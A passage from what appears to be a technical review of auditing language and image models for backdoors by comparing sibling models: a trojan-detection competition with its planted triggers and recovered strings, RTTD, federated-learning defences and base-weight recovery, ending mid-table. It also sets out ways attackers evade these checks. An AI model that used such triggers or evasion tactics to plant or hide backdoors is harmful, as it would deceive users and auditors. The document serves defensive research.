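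Krystof Mitka, who placed second, averaged the distances instead of intersecting lists. For each token made of ordinary keyboard characters, he measured how far its row in one model was from its row in each of the other four. He converted the distances to z-scores (the number of standard deviations from the average) so that pairs of models with generally larger distances didn't dominate. He took the tokens with the highest average scores as candidates.

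Averaging is more vulnerable to swamping than intersection. If a token has moved only in model 5, by a distance *t*, the average distance before conversion to z-scores is *t* for model 5 and *t*/4 for each of the others, the same as the leave-one-out formulas give for one tampered model in five. An ideal intersection would attribute no movement to the other four models, because each of them matches three others on that token.

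Mitka then had to put the candidates in order. Testing every ordering with the reward model would have been slow, so he compared the models again, this time by their activations. He added a special token to the end of each ordering, recorded the token's activations in each model's last layer, and ranked the orderings by how much these activations differed between models.

### What the two teams recovered

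The table shows the strings that the two teams submitted, with the average reward for each in brackets.

| Model | Inserted trigger | TML | Mitka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CalatheaOrnata (−12.0) | primitiveVigentDragakh (−7.0) | GributesEfficientPhonograph (−5.8) |
| 2 | A string of digits and punctuation (−7.1) | Much of the punctuation, with other text around it (−7.0) | Most of the punctuation and some digits (−6.5) |
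| 3 | SpyL4bb (−5.9) | broL4bbIll (−5.6) | red42Lbb (−4.9) |
| 4 | ILoveAppleJuice (−5.2) | An unrelated string (−7.1) | ILoveAppleJuice (−5.2) |
| 5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal! (−7.5) | GlobalactlyidesIsReal (−6.7) | GlobalWarmingIsReal (−7.3) |
| Total | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 |

Mitka recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its exclamation mark. He partly guessed the second, because only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" scored high enough and he worked out that "Global" and "ing" would complete the phrase. The organisers had helped by announcing, a month before the deadline, that some triggers were readable English and none contained spaces.

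Model 5 provides the clearest evidence that comparing siblings helped. The two teams that compared embeddings scored −6.7 and −7.3 on it, while the best of the other ten scored only −1.2. The third-placed team, Cod, searched for strings with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best candidates so far. Cod scored 0.3 on model 5 and −20.4 in total.

The results for model 1 are much less impressive. Neither team's string resembles the trigger, and several teams, including Cod, reached about −6 on this model. Model 1 was also easy to disturb. In the organisers' preliminary tests, random strings lowered its average reward from 2.78 to −0.50, while the averages for the other four models stayed at or above zero.

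TML's success on model 4 doesn't support comparing siblings either. Models 1 and 4 often gave nearly the same refusal whatever the harmful question was, so TML could use gradients to look for tokens that made this refusal less likely. The string it found for model 4 had a stronger effect than the inserted trigger but shared no tokens with it, so a string that unlocks harmful behaviour is not necessarily the one the attacker planted.

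### What the method depended on

The contestants had no clean language model, but they could check any guess with a reward model that the organisers had trained on the same dataset without the poison. They also knew what the payload was. An auditor without the reward model or that knowledge could still list a few dozen tokens that had moved unusually far, but would have much more trouble assembling them into a working trigger.

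The backdoors were also unusually strong because the organisers deliberately poisoned a quarter of the data, although earlier work by two of them had found that 5% was enough for a successful attack. With fewer poisoned examples, training updates the trigger's rows less often. Rando and colleagues leave open whether the same methods would work at lower poisoning rates.

Comparing embeddings also works only if fine-tuning could change them. Many low-rank adapters modify only the matrices inside the layers and leave the embedding table unchanged. All the distances would then be zero, even if a backdoor was present. The auditor could still compute leave-one-out residuals for the layers' matrices, but their rows don't correspond to individual tokens, so it would be much harder to recover a trigger from them.

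Rando and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone would in practice have several models with matching embedding tables and different poisoned training sets, and they call for methods that need no additional models. Outsourced training, as in Jia and colleagues' scenario, may be an exception because it gives the client such a group.

The intersection also depends on the triggers having no tokens in common. Suppose the triggers of models 2 and 3 both contained "Real", and training had moved the token's row in a similar way in both models. "Real" would rank high when the auditor compared model 2 with models 1, 4 and 5. But its rows in models 2 and 3 would be close together, so it could be missing from the list for that pair. A candidate has to be in all four of a model's lists, so "Real" would then drop out for both models.

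Averaging would weaken the signal in this case but might not lose it. If the two rows moved identically, the token's average distance would be 0.75*t* for models 2 and 3 and 0.5*t* for the other three, so it might still make the list of candidates, but possibly for the wrong models as well. An auditor who intersects the lists instead could accept tokens that appear in any three of the four. This would tolerate one shared trigger token but produce more false candidates. If training moved the two rows in quite different directions, the token would also survive the strict intersection, because the rows would still be far apart.

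### Later work on the same five models

Researchers have continued to use the competition's models, partly because their triggers are known. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) studied how to distinguish a planted trigger from other strings that unlock harmful replies, the problem that TML's string for model 4 illustrates. They took the real triggers and the contestants' strings and measured how much the average reward changed when they added a harmless phrase such as "Be concise", and when they changed the capitals or inserted special characters.

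The real triggers were more robust than the other strings in all five models. For model 1, adding phrases changed the reward by 7% for the real trigger and by an average of 136% for the other strings. The gap was smaller for model 4, at 73% against 141%. Given a randomly chosen real trigger and another random string, the test with added phrases ranks the real trigger as more trigger-like about 90% of the time, and the test with altered characters about 84%. These figures come from only five real triggers. Percentage changes also tend to exaggerate the fragility of strings that originally had little effect, because their starting reward is close to zero. The test again relies on the clean reward model from the competition.

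Zhong and Raghunathan's tests on the models showed that the size of a difference may reveal little. As a simple baseline for their weight-based monitor, they measured the length of the difference between the base model's and the fine-tuned model's activations at the middle layer, and flagged prompts for which this length was unusually large. This caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in models 1 and 2, but only 12%, 52% and 20% in models 3, 4 and 5. It also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts that contained no trigger.

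Their explanation is that RLHF taught the models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger, and both kinds of training change the activations. In model 3, for instance, the safety training often had the larger effect. Comparing the five models with one another should reduce this problem. All five normally refuse a harmful prompt that has no trigger, so much of the change from safety training would be common to them and would cancel out. When the prompt contains model 3's trigger, only model 3 should comply.

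Two papers tested ways to remove the models' backdoors. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) retrained all five models to prefer harmless replies. Ordinary training did little or nothing to remove the backdoors, even when it included Cod's approximate triggers. Training worked far better when the researchers also disturbed the models' internal activations in ways designed to bring out harmful replies. This method requires a rough idea of the payload but not the trigger, so an auditor may be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. *BEEAR* (2024) tested its removal method on models 1 and 5.

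In September 2026, a comparison with an outside model gave almost the opposite result from the competition's. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compared models 3 and 5 with the official Llama 2 7B chat model, which shares their base but isn't an ancestor of either. They trained the chat model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. Requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft were among the five highest-ranking groups out of 518. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, although Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that two separately trained chat models will differ somewhat on such requests anyway. The method did not recover either trigger.

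The changes these models share may explain the contrast. Haselhorst and colleagues describe all five models as having essentially the same backdoor with different triggers. Whatever training did to make the models comply with harmful requests may therefore be largely common to them. If so, it cancels when an auditor compares the models with one another but remains when the auditor compares one of them with a model outside the group. TML and Mitka found the trigger tokens, which are specific to each model and so do not cancel.

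## Deciding which models are outliers

A leave-one-out residual contains what is distinctive about a model, but every model is distinctive to some degree, so the auditor still has to decide which differences are too large to be benign. Jia and colleagues studied this problem in a setting where a client uses several untrusted cloud providers. Their method measures the distances between the returned models and looks for a group that are as close to each other as models from honest providers should be.

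### Repeating a stretch of training

The method, Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD), divides a training job into short stretches. One provider does the whole job and returns the weights after each stretch. For some stretches, the client also sends the same starting weights, data and settings to all the other providers and collects their results.

Honest versions differ because each provider shuffles the data differently and its hardware rounds numbers slightly differently. These differences stay small over a short stretch of training. A provider that plants a backdoor has to teach the model something extra, which should move its weights further. The client sees only the returned weights, so a dishonest provider can add poisoned data, train for longer or change the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

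One of the jobs in the paper has 45 stretches, so repeating just one at 15 extra providers costs a third as much as the whole job. If the main provider tampers with only one stretch, the client has a 1 in 45 chance of checking it. Jia and colleagues argue that the effect of such a brief attack may not last, because later training can erase a backdoor that the provider doesn't reinforce.

### Finding the clean pairs

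The client measures the distance between every pair of returned models. With 16 providers there are 120 pairs. If at least eight providers are clean, at least 28 of these pairs consist of two clean models. The client doesn't know which ones, so it sorts the 120 distances and finds the run of 28 consecutive values with the lowest variance. It uses that run as its estimate of how far apart clean models normally are.

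Geometry helps explain why this should work. Suppose benign variation moves every model's weights by a length *s*, and tampering moves model *i*'s weights by a further length tᵢ. If all these movements are unrelated, their squared lengths add up to the squared straight-line distance between two models' weights, just as squared lengths add in the leave-one-out residuals.

| Pair | Squared distance | Distances if s = 1 and three tampered models have t = 1, 2 and 3 |
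|---|---|---|
| Two clean models | 2s² | 1.41 for every pair |
| One clean, one tampered | 2s² + tᵢ² | 1.73, 2.45 or 3.32 |
| Two differently tampered models | 2s² + tᵢ² + tⱼ² | 2.65, 3.46 or 3.87 |

Every pair of clean models is the same distance apart, however many clean models there are, while the distances between other pairs vary. The experiments produced this pattern with a different distance measure. With eight clean and eight tampered models, all 28 clean pairs fell into a single bar of the histogram, and the other 92 pairs spread over a wide range.

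The scatter depends on the alterations differing in size, not only in content. If *t* were 2 for all eight tampered models, the 64 pairs of one clean and one tampered model would all be 2.45 apart, and their distances would vary as little as those of the clean pairs. An auditor could break the tie by preferring the shorter distances, but RTTD uses only the variance.

### Testing each provider against the cluster

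In a group with eight clean members, a clean provider should have seven distances, one to each of the other clean models, that resemble those in the cluster. The client sorts the provider's 15 distances and compares each run of seven consecutive values with the cluster. If any run is compatible with the cluster, the client treats the provider as clean.

The comparison uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which assesses whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same source. For every value *x*, the test compares the share of each set that is at or below *x*, and it finds the largest gap between the two shares. For example, if 80% of the cluster's distances are below 0.1 but none of the provider's are, the gap is at least 0.8. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both sets come from the same source. RTTD flags a provider when the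 p-value is below 0.01. These p-values are approximate because the test assumes the numbers are independent, but many of the distances involve the same models.

When there are few providers, Jia and colleagues replace the KS test with one based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the absolute differences between each number and the median of all the numbers. For the distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 6.0, the median is 1.2 and the differences are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 4.8, so the MAD is 0.1. The value 6.0 is 48 MADs from the median, but only about two standard deviations from the average. Like the median, the MAD resists masking as long as outliers are a minority.

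In this version of RTTD, the client expresses each relevant distance as a number of MADs from the cluster's centre. It flags the provider if the upper quartile of these figures exceeds the largest figure within the cluster. This rule made no errors with five or more providers. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the upper quartile somewhat arbitrarily, based on their own results, and can't say whether it would suit other settings.

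### Results with sixteen providers

The main experiments used small image classifiers trained on datasets such as CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (traffic signs). Eight simulated providers trained honestly, and eight others each planted a backdoor using a different method or trigger. Three of the backdoors used visible marks such as a white square, and the rest used subtler changes, such as slightly warping the whole image or adding a pattern generated by another neural network. The tested stretch of training normally began halfway through and lasted five passes through the data.

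Over 15 runs with varying settings, RTTD classified 240 providers and made one error, an accuracy of 99.6%. It caught every malicious provider, always with a p-value below 0.001. The error was a false alarm about an honest provider early in training, with a p-value of 0.002. The runs included 120 tests of honest providers at a threshold of 0.01, so about one false alarm would be expected by chance. A threshold of 0.001 would have avoided the error, but that is known only in hindsight.

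In some runs the starting weights already contained a backdoor. RTTD still passed the honest providers, with an average p-value of 0.65, compared with 0.69 when the starting weights were clean. Passing them was correct, but the client would get no warning about the backdoor that the models all inherited.

Jia and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse, an established method that examines one model at a time. It searches for a small input change that makes the model assign many images to the same class, and uses the MAD to judge whether the change needed for one class is unusually small. When the provider cut the learning rate on its poisoned data to a hundredth of the normal rate, Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models. RTTD doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, so lowering the learning rate is less useful against it.

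The only language test was small. Three honest providers and two malicious ones fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to sort news stories by topic. One malicious provider used special words as a trigger, and the other used a particular sentence structure. RTTD classified all five providers correctly.

### Why a clean minority can be enough

RTTD needed about six clean providers to exceed 95% accuracy, almost regardless of the total number of providers. Six were enough out of eight, and also out of 22, where only 15 of the 231 pairs consist of two clean providers. RTTD doesn't need a clean majority because it assumes, like Malek's model, that tampered models don't agree with one another.

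The number six comes mainly from the KS test, which can't give a very low p-value from little data. The p-value is lowest when the two sets don't overlap at all. If one set has *a* numbers and the other has *b*, there are (a + b)! / (a! b!) equally likely ways to interleave them, and the sets are completely separate in only two of these. The table shows what this means for a malicious provider.

| Clean providers | Distances in the cluster | Distances compared with it | Lowest possible p-value |
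|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 0.0000003 |

With four or fewer clean providers, the test cannot flag any provider at the 0.01 threshold. With five, it can do so only if the two sets hardly overlap. The first row matches Jia and colleagues' result with five providers, where backdoored models had p-values of 0.2. It also implies that the BERT result, with three clean providers, must depend on a different threshold or the MAD version.

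The client also has to state in advance how many providers are clean, because this sets the size of the cluster. If it assumes that eight out of 16 are clean when only six are, it looks for a cluster of 28 pairs. Only 15 pairs are clean, so at least 13 pairs in the cluster include a tampered model. Assuming too few clean providers is safer, but it gives the test less data, so the test may miss a malicious provider.

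### When the backdoors are identical

Jia and colleagues relaxed the assumption of distinct backdoors to help clients with only three providers. Such a client could send the same job to each provider five times and treat the results as 15 models. But a malicious provider would probably use the same backdoor each time. In their test, one of the three providers was malicious and returned the same backdoored model for all five jobs.

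This leaves ten clean models and five tampered ones. The tampered models were identical copies, without the random variation of honest training, so the ten distances between them were smaller than those between clean models and formed a tighter cluster. But the client was looking for a cluster of 45 distances, one for each pair of clean models, and ten were too few. RTTD therefore found the clean cluster and identified the malicious provider.

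The result could easily have been different. The 50 pairs of one clean and one tampered model also bunched together, because every clean model was compared with the same backdoored one. These pairs were numerous enough to fill the client's cluster, and the method succeeded only because the clean pairs were more tightly bunched. If ten of the models had been identical copies of the backdoored one and only five had been clean, the copies would have formed 45 pairs with almost no distance between the models in each, and RTTD would have flagged the clean models. Jia and colleagues expect many errors once the tampered models are at least as numerous as the clean ones. If the backdoors are distinct, however, six clean models out of 15 are enough.

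A client might notice that some models match more closely than random variation should allow. Attackers could prevent this by retraining the same backdoor with a different random order each time. In the geometric example, two models with the same tampering would then be 1.41 apart, the same distance as two clean ones.

### What to measure

The results depend on how the client measures the distance between two models. Jia and colleagues compared five measures:

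| Measure | What the client compares | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The models' weights, as two long lists of numbers | Worked in ordinary tests, failed when attackers used a low learning rate |
| Aligned weights | The same, after matching up the hidden units | Almost identical to the first |
| Outputs | Scores for each class on clean test images | Worked in ordinary tests, probably easier to evade than Zest |
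| Activations | Activations in the last hidden layer, using a similarity measure called CKA | Also withstood the low learning rate, but expensive to compute |
| Zest | Signatures built from each model's answers to partly hidden images | Also withstood the low learning rate and attempts at imitation |

Zest, their preferred measure, uses a set of reference images. The client divides each image into segments, hides random combinations of them, and records how the model classifies each version. It then fits a linear formula that estimates how much each segment contributes to each class. For a picture of a stop sign, the segment containing the word "STOP" might have a large coefficient for the correct class. The model's signature is the list of coefficients for all the reference images. The distance between two models is the cosine distance between their signatures, which is one minus their cosine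 similarity. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) describes another use of Zest, testing for pirated models, where a small distance is suspicious.

Weight distance is unreliable because it counts changes in every direction equally, while a model's behaviour can depend heavily on a few directions. In the geometric example, a malicious change one-tenth as long as the benign variation would increase the distance from a clean model by only 0.25%, but it could change the output completely if it lies in a direction that the trigger activates strongly. An attacker can exploit this by training the backdoor with a low learning rate, which keeps the weights close to their starting point. In the experiments, the distances for backdoored models then clustered together and could overlap with those for clean models. Weight distance can also wrongly flag a clean model if someone has reordered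 its hidden units.

Jia and colleagues also tested Zest against simulated attackers who knew about it. These attackers trained their own clean model, then trained the backdoored model to match its answers on partly hidden images. This brought the backdoored model closer to clean models, but never as close as two clean models are to each other. Even knowing the exact reference images helped the attackers very little.

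Zest works even though the reference images don't contain the trigger. Jia and colleagues reason that any backdoor changes a model's overall behaviour. The cryptographic constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues are exceptions, but the claim held for every attack Jia and colleagues tried. Even models whose backdoors worked no better than chance were clearly separated from clean models. This suggests that the distance mostly reflects side effects of the altered training. If so, RTTD might also flag a provider that had merely used the wrong settings.

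### Conditions under which the method fails

RTTD works only while clean models stay close together. When the client used a learning rate ten times higher, the distances between clean models varied so much that RTTD could no longer reliably identify the clean cluster. Accuracy fell to 74% at the very start of training, when the weights were still random. Most fine-tuning avoids this drop because it starts from a trained model.

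All the providers also had the same data and instructions. Siblings that different people fine-tuned for different purposes don't have this in common, so clean ones may be as far apart as tampered ones.

Another obstacle is that Zest works only for classifiers. Extending RTTD to models that generate text would require a distance between their behaviours, and Jia and colleagues knew of none. *LLM DNA* (2025) proposes a candidate. It gives both models the same random sample of prompts x₁, x₂, … and converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance is the average, over many such samples, of

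√(‖f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₁)‖² + ‖f₁(x₂) − f₂(x₂)‖² + …)

where f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the lists for the two models' replies to prompt x. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) also compares replies to a shared set of prompts, and its distances reveal families of models as well as outliers. The paper cautions that the distances depend on the choice of prompts, the method of converting replies into numbers and the settings for generating text. With only one reply per prompt, they also include the randomness of generation.

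These distances are designed to map how models are related. A backdoored language model answers most prompts normally, so if no prompt contains the trigger, its replies may hardly differ from those of a clean sibling. Zest could pick up side effects in image classifiers, but a distance based on the meaning of replies may be too coarse to do the same for language models.

### The same problem in federated learning

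Federated learning has produced a larger body of work on choosing among untrusted models. Many participants, such as hospitals, each train a copy of a shared model on their private data. They send their changes, called updates, to a server, which averages them to produce the next version. Like an auditor of sibling models, the server has several changes to the same starting model, none known to be clean. But it doesn't have to classify every participant correctly, as long as the combined update is sound.

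Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed weighted average can tolerate even one malicious participant. They proposed Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to its neighbours. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the original formula. With *n* participants, of whom at most *f* are malicious, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The server uses the update with the lowest score. Krum assumes *n* is at least 2f + 3.

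Suppose seven participants send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 5.0 and 5.0, and the server allows for two attackers. Krum then scores each update by adding the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. The update 1.2 scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06, while each 5.0 scores 26.65 because it has only one close neighbour. But if four participants sent 5.0, each of them would score zero and Krum would choose the attackers' value.

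Krum's guarantee also depends on how much the clean updates vary. For a slightly adapted version, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared distance between the chosen update and the clean average is at most

6 × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

times the average squared distance of the clean updates from that same average. With ten participants, this factor is 6.75 for one attacker and 18 for four. If the clean updates are widely scattered, the guarantee allows a large error even when there are few attackers.

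FoolsGold, the rule proposed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018), makes the opposite assumption. It assumes that honest participants send different updates because their data differ, while one attacker operating many fake accounts sends similar updates from all of them. The server adds up each participant's updates over time, measures the cosine similarity between these totals, and gives less weight to participants who closely resemble another. FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 fake accounts against ten honest participants. It did worst against a single attacker, because no other participant was sending similar updates.

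In the same experiments, each honest participant had images from just one class, so honest updates varied more than malicious ones. As a result, Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates, removed honest participants. If four of ten updates are nearly identical and the other six are scattered, Krum favours the four, while FoolsGold suppresses them. Choosing between the two methods requires outside knowledge, such as how similar the participants' data is.

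### How these rules perform now

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested many such rules under the same conditions. Its CIFAR-10 experiments had 100 participants, ten of them malicious, and the server normally picked ten participants at random for each round. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, near the end of each attack.

| Rule | Fixed trigger, over many rounds | Optimised trigger (IBA), over many rounds | Fixed trigger, all attackers in one round with enlarged updates |
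|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2 | 100 | 99.4 |
| Median | 59.5 | 100 | 49.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 100 | 75.8 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 100 | 100 |

Krum was by far the best of these four against the ordinary attack. It failed when all the attackers took part in one round and enlarged their updates, which left those updates far from the honest ones but closer to one another. The median had no effect on the ordinary attack, because the attackers poisoned only part of their data and their updates differed only subtly from the rest. FoolsGold made the results worse, perhaps partly because an average round had only one attacker, but it did no better when they all attacked together.

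None of the four rules stopped IBA, an attack that trains a second network to design the trigger. This is partly because the trigger exploits features that the model already associates with the target class. The trigger worked up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned anything, so rejecting their updates could not have eliminated the attack.

The rules also reduced accuracy on a handwriting dataset when nobody attacked, from 74.8% with plain averaging to 68.2% with Krum, 54.1% with the median and 10.2% with FoolsGold. Each participant had a different person's handwriting, so rules that discard or suppress unusual updates may have lost useful information.

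Malicious updates to a language model can closely resemble each other while clean updates vary more, as FoolsGold assumes. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when ten participants fine-tuned a shared language model with low-rank adapters and up to four of them planted the same backdoor. Two existing defences that keep the main cluster of updates did very badly on Llama 2 7B with a backdoor that made the model give negative or insulting replies. FLAME caught between 7.5% and 31.25% of malicious updates, depending on the attack, and FreqFed caught between 1.25% and 45%. Both wrongly rejected about half of the clean updates, so rejecting participants at random would have been better.

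FedGraph links two participants if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8, and groups participants by their position in the resulting network. In one example, each of the four malicious participants was linked to the other three, and the six clean participants had no links. The clean updates didn't resemble one another, but having no links gave the clean participants identical positions, so they still formed the majority group. FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates on average and wrongly rejected 2.33% of clean ones. It still requires a clean majority, but the clean updates don't have to be similar.

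These results warrant caution because the trained models could apparently hardly produce sensible text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and guessing at random among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000. Chen and colleagues report 353 with FedGraph and more than 100,000 with plain averaging, FLAME and FreqFed.

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) obtained much better results with existing rules in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. They also fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models with ten participants, but all the participants were honest and some had unknowingly used poisoned data. Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero when fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, but became ineffective when a majority did. For FreqFed, differences in how similar the participants'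 data was probably explain much of the contrast. Zhao and colleagues gave everyone similar data in their main experiments, which should make clean updates resemble one another, while Chen and colleagues deliberately gave each participant a different mixture.

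## Building a baseline from the models themselves

An auditor without a trusted reference can compute a substitute, called a consensus baseline, from the sibling models. The auditor can try to reconstruct the base model's weights, average the siblings into one working model, or accept only outputs that several siblings could have produced. None of these baselines removes a component that the siblings share, but they differ in how much other tampering they tolerate and in what the auditor can learn from them.

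### Recovering the base weights

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen introduced Spectral DeTuning in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024). The method reconstructs a base model from several models fine-tuned from it with low-rank adapters. They present it as an attack because others may be able to recover the original model even when a company publishes only safety-trained versions. An auditor could use it to obtain a missing base model.

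The method is meant for adapters that the trainers have already added into the weights. An adapter supplied as a separate file needs no recovery, since it already is the weight difference. For each weight matrix, the method looks for one base estimate B* and a separate remainder M_i for each sibling that together minimise

‖W_1 − (B* + M_1)‖² + … + ‖W_n − (B* + M_n)‖²

Here ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries, and no remainder may have a rank above *r*, the rank of the adapters. The procedure has three steps:

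1. Set B* to the average of all the siblings.
2. Subtract B* from each sibling, apply singular value decomposition to the result, and keep the *r* largest pieces as M_i.
3. Subtract each M_i from its sibling, set B* to the average of the results, and return to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 each solve half of the problem exactly. The *r* largest pieces form the closest matrix of rank *r*, and the average is the matrix with the smallest total squared distance to the siblings, so the error never rises from one round to the next.

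An idealised example shows why B* approaches the true base. Suppose five siblings have equally strong adapters that act in separate directions. Their average is the base plus a fifth of each adapter. Subtracting this average from sibling 1 leaves four fifths of sibling 1's own adapter and minus one fifth of each of the others, so the largest pieces of the difference come from sibling 1's adapter. Removing those pieces from sibling 1 leaves the base plus a fifth of its adapter. When the auditor does the same for every sibling and averages the five results, each adapter's share in B* falls to 1/25. Each further round divides that share by five.

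Real adapters overlap and differ in strength. Horwitz and colleagues found that convergence could be slow and inaccurate at high ranks, so they start with a rank below *r* and raise it whenever progress stalls. In a test on the image generator Stable Diffusion, this increased the share of layers with a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁶ or less from under 40% to over 95%.

Two siblings are not enough to separate their adapters. If both adapters have rank 8, their difference normally has rank 16, and there are many ways to split it into two parts of rank 8. A third sibling resolves this, because a direction that occurs in model 1's differences from both model 2 and model 3 must come from model 1. TML used the same reasoning to find trigger tokens. Three siblings would be enough with exact arithmetic and adapters that don't overlap, but the main experiments used between five and twelve.

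### Estimating the ranks

The auditor may not know the rank of each adapter. Subtracting one sibling's weights from another's cancels the base, so the rank of the difference is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. Horwitz and colleagues measure the rank of every pairwise difference, then find the set of adapter ranks with the smallest total that is consistent with all these measurements.

For example, suppose the differences between three siblings have ranks 24 (models 1 and 2), 40 (models 1 and 3) and 48 (models 2 and 3). The smallest adapter ranks consistent with these differences are 8, 16 and 32 for models 1, 2 and 3. In hundreds of tests with adapters of different ranks, this procedure always gave the right answer.

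The pairwise ranks also reveal a model that doesn't belong to the family. Horwitz and colleagues mixed one model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 into a group based on version 1.5. Its difference from every other model had full rank, while the differences among the rest had low rank, so the outlier was easy to identify and remove. The same check should detect a sibling that someone tampered with by retraining whole matrices, but it would not detect a backdoor that fits inside an ordinary adapter.

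### How close the recovered weights are

Horwitz and colleagues compared the method with two simpler substitutes for the base: a single fine-tuned model and the plain average of all the siblings. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, averaged over layers, so a value lower by 1 means an error ten times smaller.

| Base model | Siblings used | One fine-tuned model | Plain average | Spectral DeTuning |
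|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (image classifier) | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on example conversations | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on preferences | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The plain average is only slightly better than a single sibling, while Spectral DeTuning cuts the squared error by a further factor of at least ten million. The recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a scale of visual difference where zero means identical, images from the recovered Stable Diffusion scored 0.009 against the original's images, compared with 0.482 for the plain average. These adapters came from a public marketplace, so the method doesn't depend on laboratory conditions. Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

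### When every sibling has the same change

Suppose every sibling has a rank-8 adapter, and one of its eight pieces is an identical change S, such as the same backdoor. Two decompositions then fit the siblings perfectly:

| Recovered base | Remainder of each sibling | Rank of the remainder | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | S and the sibling's own seven pieces | 8 | 0 |
| B + S | The sibling's own seven pieces | 7 | 0 |

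Spectral DeTuning would favour the tampered base. The average it starts from contains all of S, so subtracting that average removes S from every sibling's residual. The later steps then find no S in the residuals and leave it in the base. Estimating the adapter ranks from pairwise differences strengthens this bias. Those differences have rank 14, so each adapter's estimated rank is 7, which is too low for the true base to fit.

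In this case, the fit would be perfect even though the recovered base still contained the backdoor, so the auditor would get no warning. The remaining error in the fit is normally an excellent guide to how accurate the recovered base is, with a correlation of 0.994 in Horwitz and colleagues' experiments.

If only some siblings have the change, the estimated base includes it only when most of them do. Suppose five siblings each have a rank-8 adapter, and an attacker adds the same rank-1 change to four of them. Subtracting the true base leaves remainders of ranks 9, 9, 9, 9 and 8, a total of 44. Subtracting the tampered base, which includes the change, leaves ranks 8, 8, 8, 8 and 9, a total of 41. The procedure chooses the base with the smaller total, so the one clean sibling appears to have an extra change.

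Changes that are similar but not identical may cause less trouble. Averaging twelve unrelated, equally large adapters should divide the squared error by twelve. Averaging the twelve Mistral models trained on conversations divided it by only about four, probably because their training data came from the same collection and their adapters had something in common, although adapters of very unequal size could have a similar effect. Spectral DeTuning still recovered the base accurately.

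### Fully fine-tuned siblings

The method works only if the remainders have limited rank. If they can have any rank, every matrix fits perfectly as the base, because the auditor can set each remainder to the difference between that model's weights and the matrix. Horwitz and colleagues describe full fine-tuning as probably the hardest case, and no later method appears to have solved it.

Part of the base model may be recoverable even from full fine-tunes, because training leaves some stored numbers unchanged. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) checked three fine-tunes of one released model and found that 81% of the entries in the embedding table were identical to the original, compared with 6% or 7% in the layers it sampled. So if several siblings have exactly the same number in the same position of the embedding table, it is probably the base model's value. An auditor could rebuild much of the table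 this way, but not the layers.

The plain average of the fine-tunes is a poor substitute for the base because they often move in similar directions. One model in *Altair-Nidhogg* had moved a distance of 6.34 from the original. Two unrelated movements of that length would leave the models about 9.0 apart, but the ten fine-tunes were only 6.5 to 7.8 apart. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap directly in image models and found cosine similarities of about 0.55 between the weight differences of models fine-tuned for the same task. At that similarity, even the average of a thousand fine-tunes would be about 74% as far from the base as a single fine-tune.

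The average is closer to a typical sibling than to the base, which makes it more useful as a working model. It retains the effects of the siblings' common training and reduces their individual peculiarities.

### Averaging the siblings into one model

Model merging combines the weights of several models into one. Developers mostly use it to improve performance, but Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed it as a defence against backdoors. They fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Five copies each had a different backdoor, which made the model call a positive review negative. Poisoned examples made up 20% of the training data.

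The table gives the attack success rate in per cent. The last column shows how often the trigger changes a clean model's verdict, which is the lowest rate a defence can reasonably be expected to reach.

| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Merged with one clean model | All five backdoored models merged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
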